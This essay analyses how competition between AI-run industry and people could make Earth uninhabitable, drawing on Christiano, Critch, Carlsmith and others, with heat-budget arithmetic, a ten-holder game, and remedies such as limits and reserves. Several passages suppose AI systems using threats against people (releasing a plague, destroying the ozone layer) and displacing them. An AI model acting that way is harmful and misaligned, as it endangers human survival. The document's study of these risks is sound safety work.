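Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Many concern people who can't make their AI do what they want, or who don't try to compete. The fourth, which he calls human fragility, matters most here. An AI that cared only about paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague, or by ruining natural ecosystems that people rely on. He suggests another exception in the comments on *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. He says AI should make people richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict, which could be a war or "a race for scarce resources". A limited capacity for heat is a scarce resource in this sense.

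The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the same weakness in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", saying that good values may "need to protect the frail biological humans". He also lists "direct disvalue created via instrumental strategies", meaning that the most effective way to get ahead may itself involve something people consider bad. Running reactors far beyond the heat ceiling would be an example.

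Carlsmith also explains why hiring capable AI doesn't make up for human fragility. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work of protecting their children, and the parents' values direct that work. Hiring a stronger guard doesn't make the children any less fragile. Similarly, AI could run people's factories and fight their wars as well as any rival AI could, but the people would still need breathable air and survivable temperatures.

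The argument that a fair share fails to protect people can be set out in steps:

1. A holder gains influence by running more industry, which damages the atmosphere or another commons.
2. Machines can tolerate conditions that kill people.
3. The damage therefore costs a holder made up of machines less than it costs people.
4. People who copy that holder keep their share of industry but add to the damage.
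5. People can therefore keep a fair share of the world and still lose a habitable planet.

People could use their share for some protection, such as sealed cities, but this would take a lot of energy. A person needs food energy at a rate of about 100 watts. If crops store 1% of the light they receive as food, and lamps turn 60% of their electricity into light, growing that food indoors takes about 17 kilowatts. For eight billion people, that is roughly 140 TW, seven times humanity's present energy use and nearly a quarter of the 1 °C heat ceiling. Making food from microbes might take much less. Either way, machines wouldn't need to use energy for this, so people would have less left over for growth than machines would.

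### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes how this might happen without anyone planning it. Companies buy software that recommends business decisions, and soon the software manages their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start trading mostly with each other, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

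At first, people get many cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone sees the danger, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up "resources critical to human survival but non-critical to machines". Critch's examples are farmland, drinking water and oxygen in the air.

Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, or with banks automating and keeping up with the new companies, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Likewise, shutting down one company wouldn't help much if competition pushed another to take its place.

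In the fastest version, three automated organisations cover the planet with factories that build factories. To avoid fighting, they divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, though air would still move freely between them. Each factory takes six hours to build and produces five more a day. If each also released a megawatt of heat, growth from a single factory would reach the 1 °C ceiling in a little over 11 days. Shortages of energy and materials would presumably slow this growth, but it would still be too fast for anyone to negotiate a treaty.

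Critch's three examples are not equally plausible. Farmland is the easiest to lose, because solar panels and factories compete for it directly, but it is also the easiest to protect with property rights. A fair share protects people from losing farmland if they own enough of it and can defend it. Water is the next easiest to protect, because people can own a reservoir, though not the rain that fills it.

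Oxygen is the least likely to run out. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning coal at 100 TW would use a little over 200 billion tonnes of oxygen a year, or about 0.02% of the total, so using up even a tenth would take around 500 years. The carbon dioxide would make the planet unbearable long before then. Machines might benefit from having less oxygen around them because it corrodes metal, but filling a sealed building with nitrogen would be much cheaper than changing the whole atmosphere.

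Another reasonable objection is that owners wouldn't let this happen if their AI did what they wanted. The AI should warn them that their food supply was in danger, and the most powerful governments could then restrain the companies. This objection is strong against a disaster nobody notices, but weaker if every owner understands the danger and would still lose by being the only one to stop.

### Whether machines drift towards conditions that kill people

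Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry make a much stronger claim. They argue that AI able to maintain itself would eventually make Earth lethal to people even if it began with good goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out their argument in nine steps without endorsing it. The main reasoning is as follows:

1. No system can foresee or control all the effects of its own actions.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself keeps changing in ways it didn't intend.
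3. Some of these changes help a part of the system to spread, so they become more common, as in biological evolution.
4. The control needed to prevent this is greater than any system can have.
5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, so as the machines spread, they destroy biological life.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays named after the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such AI is not to build it.

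The claim about control is the hardest to accept, and people who discussed *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also identified it as the crux. Small errors are surely unavoidable, but one commenter objects that they needn't make the whole system fail, since people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. The essay compares harmful changes to cancer cells, which the immune system usually but not always suppresses. That comparison makes the danger plausible but doesn't show that suppression must eventually fail.

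The essay's claim about incompatible conditions is also too strong. It points out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but manufacturers keep these inside the equipment, and people work in the surrounding rooms at about 21 °C. A steel furnace likewise doesn't need hot surroundings. Waste heat does escape, and it would warm the planet whether or not the machines' goals had drifted.

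The theory's most useful point is that an AI would need some reason other than its own survival to protect living things. People may protect the environment because they would die without it and have seen smaller societies collapse after damaging theirs, but machines don't depend on living things in this way.

### Values that lose in competition

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of bad competition. One is a negative-sum dynamic, such as an arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and would benefit from an agreement. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people coordinate to avoid such dynamics.

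An agreement doesn't help if one side likes the bad result. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would prefer not to waste material that could become paperclips, but a locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no plan with less burning would appeal to it more. On Earth, an owner that valued industrial growth for its own sake would also see nothing to gain from a heat ceiling.

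Carlsmith says locusts are an extreme case, chosen to show how the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. A commenter on his talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, which would let other owners keep most of what they hold. Defence is harder on a shared planet, because a wall or an army that stops invaders doesn't stop a neighbour's waste heat. The army would have to attack the neighbour's reactors to do that.

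### What machines lose on a hotter planet

The argument depends on warming harming machines less than people, though it would certainly harm machines somewhat. A steam plant running between 600 and 300 kelvin would lose about 3% of its output if its surroundings warmed by 10 °C, because its maximum efficiency would fall from 50% to 48.3%. Solar panels would lose 3–4% of theirs. A chip at 80 °C would need a cooler about 30% larger to shed its heat into air at 45 °C instead of 35 °C.

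*Thinking Inside the Rainforest*, an online essay, argues that hot, humid places are much harder on machines than people assume. Robots there need active cooling, sealed casings, regular cleaning and a reliable power supply. These costs are a good reason to expect fewer robots in rainforests. But owners can pay to protect robots from these conditions, while a person outdoors at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C dies within hours.

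| Change | Effect on people | Effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C of warming | lethal heatwaves, failed crops | 3–4% less power, larger coolers |
| More acidic oceans | fewer fish and shellfish | almost none |
| Thinner ozone layer | more skin cancer, damaged crops | plastics wear out faster |
| Soot and dust | lung and heart disease | dirty panels, clogged filters |
| Rising seas | flooded cities and farms | flooded ports and factories |

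People and machines both benefit from clean air and ports that don't flood, but a machine holder would lose too little from warming to have much reason to limit its growth. Growing from 600 TW to 5,900 TW would give it nearly ten times the energy, while the resulting 10 °C of warming would take away about 4% of that energy. Its own interests might not stop it until added heat reached around 30 PW, or 50 times the 1 °C ceiling, when Earth would be close to losing its oceans.

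Rising seas and stronger storms would cost an AI-run industry more, but an industry that rebuilds itself every year could move inland much more easily than a city of ten million people. The holder of a share might also cool the planet too far, shading the Earth until crops failed, because colder air would suit its computers.

Machines would have a stronger reason for restraint while they still depended on people. If human technicians repaired the chip factories, or human customers bought most of the output, a climate that killed those people would also ruin the industry. This protection would weaken as robots took over repairs and machines became each other's main customers.

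### Small holders, threats and trade

The AI in Christiano's example uses too little energy for its waste heat to do much harm. At today's energy use, its 1% share is 0.2 TW, which would cause 0.0003 °C of warming. Even if total waste heat reached a ceiling of 1 °C of warming, the AI's share would cause only 0.01 °C.

Keeping a holder's share small protects less well against other pollutants. The world made roughly a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons a year when production peaked in the 1980s. Even if making a tonne took 100 billion joules, that would need only about 3 gigawatts, a two-thousandth of a 6 TW quota. A holder with 1% of the world could therefore badly damage the ozone layer by itself. Making synthetic diseases might take even fewer resources.

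This gives machines a threat of the kind Christiano describes. An AI could credibly threaten to ruin the ozone layer because it would lose little by doing so. If people made the same threat, they would mostly be threatening themselves. They would instead need to threaten something the AI valued, such as its power stations or chip supply, and people with 99% of the world's resources could do that quite convincingly.

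People could also offer AI systems legal rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, warn that conflicting goals will by default put people and human-level AI into strategic competition, which could turn violent. They propose rights such as owning property and making contracts, so that both sides gain more from trade than from fighting. An AI that expected to profit from people for decades would have a reason to keep them alive.

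A commenter in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* doubts that this would last. People might eventually earn less than it costs to keep them, as happened to horses after cars arrived. The commenter adds that economic growth in space might make room for everyone. That growth could help people afford more things, but they would still depend on Earth's atmosphere.

### A game with ten holders

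A simple game shows how holders can overheat the planet without any hostility. Ten equal holders each decide whether to build reactors that release 60 TW of heat. The electricity is worth 10 points to the builder. The heat warms the planet by 0.1 °C, which costs every holder 2 points, including the builder. If n holders build, then:

result for each builder = 10 − 2n

result for everyone else = −2n

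| Holders who build | Each builder | Each non-builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 9 | −8 | −18 |
| 10 | −10 | – |

Whatever the others do, a holder does 8 points better by building. It gets 8 instead of 0 if nobody else builds, and −10 instead of −18 if all nine others do. So all ten build, the planet warms by 1 °C, and each holder ends up 10 points worse off than if nobody had built. This can happen even if every holder is human, is fully informed and cares about the others' children.

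Human holders would sometimes avoid this. If six of them merged, the new owner would lose 12 points from each set of reactors and gain only 10, so it would stop building. Repeating the game every year could also help. Suppose the holders agree not to build, and all of them build every year from then on if anyone breaks the agreement. A holder who cheats gains 8 points in the first year but loses 10 in every later year, so cheating leaves them worse off overall if they value next year's points at more than about 44% of this year's.

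If a machine holder that loses only 0.2 points for each 0.1 °C replaces one of the ten, it gains 8 points when everyone builds, while each human holder loses 10. It therefore prefers the outcome that is worst for people, even though it is not hostile to them. The human holders can't punish it for breaking the agreement by building too, because it would still gain 8 points every year. They would have to retaliate differently, such as by refusing to trade with it or destroying its reactors.

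The nine human holders could also pay the machine holder not to build. If it builds, it gains 9.8 points after its own small loss, and they lose 18 in total. If they offered it 10 points, about 1.1 each, everyone would be better off. With five machine holders and five human ones, people lose 10 points for each set of machine-owned reactors, so they could only just offer enough to prevent it. With six machine holders, people lose 8 points, which is less than the machines gain, so they can't offer enough. A fair share does help people in this game, but only while it is large enough for them to pay the machine holders not to build.

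The result depends on the chosen numbers, and points are a poor way to count deaths. People would surely value their lives at more than 2 points, but they can't pay more than they have. The farmer would also have the same problem with some human holders as with the machine. An owner who lived in a cooled building in a cold country and earned nothing from farming might lose as little from warming as a data center does.

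### Limits, reserves and AI that cares about living conditions

Critch proposes making sure that AI systems themselves strongly prefer not to push people aside or let them die out, and reducing the competitive pressure on everyone. Critch considers both remedies valuable and thinks both may be necessary, but says researchers still need to work out how much competition is tolerable. For heat, at least, that limit can be expressed in watts.

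An agreed limit would solve the game for ten human holders, since all of them prefer it. A machine holder would need to be paid or forced to accept it. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require restricting some kinds of competition, including by banning the creation of locust-like agents, but he finds this frightening. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny or prevent people from learning and trying new things. A heat limit would require less control than most such rules, because inspectors could count power stations without knowing what the owners valued or what the machines were computing. The authority would still need enough force to shut down a large holder's reactors.

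A reserved zone seems simpler than a fair share. *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests reserving the Earth, or the whole solar system, for people forever. Reserving the whole planet makes much more sense than reserving a continent, because air and water don't cross a boundary in empty space. In AI 2040, a scenario with a similar idea, the robot economy moves mostly into space to protect Earth's environment. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* (2026) calls this "a bit optimistic", because people would still need a lot of economic activity around them and the move itself would have costs. Industry on Earth might also reach the ceiling before industry in space could replace it.

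A reserve also wouldn't stop its own inhabitants from overheating it. Ten human holders on a planet with no machine owners would still face the same incentives as in the original game, so they would need a limit too.

The remaining possibility is that AI cares about people's living conditions, but judging by the game, it would have to care quite a lot. With one machine holder and nine human ones, the machine gains 9.8 points by building and people lose 18, so it would hold back only if it gave their losses more than about 54% of the weight it gave its own gains. Caring slightly might be enough for a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight, because it would give up so little. Giving up reactors on Earth would be a much larger sacrifice while most industry was still there. An AI with a firm rule against making places unliveable would be safer than one that weighed people's losses at a few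 percent of its own, provided the rule survived as the AI changed.

People's own AI would need such a rule too. If an owner told it only to protect the family's share of the world's wealth, it would follow that instruction by building the reactors in every round of the game. The owner would also have to tell it that the family wants summers cool enough to go outside.
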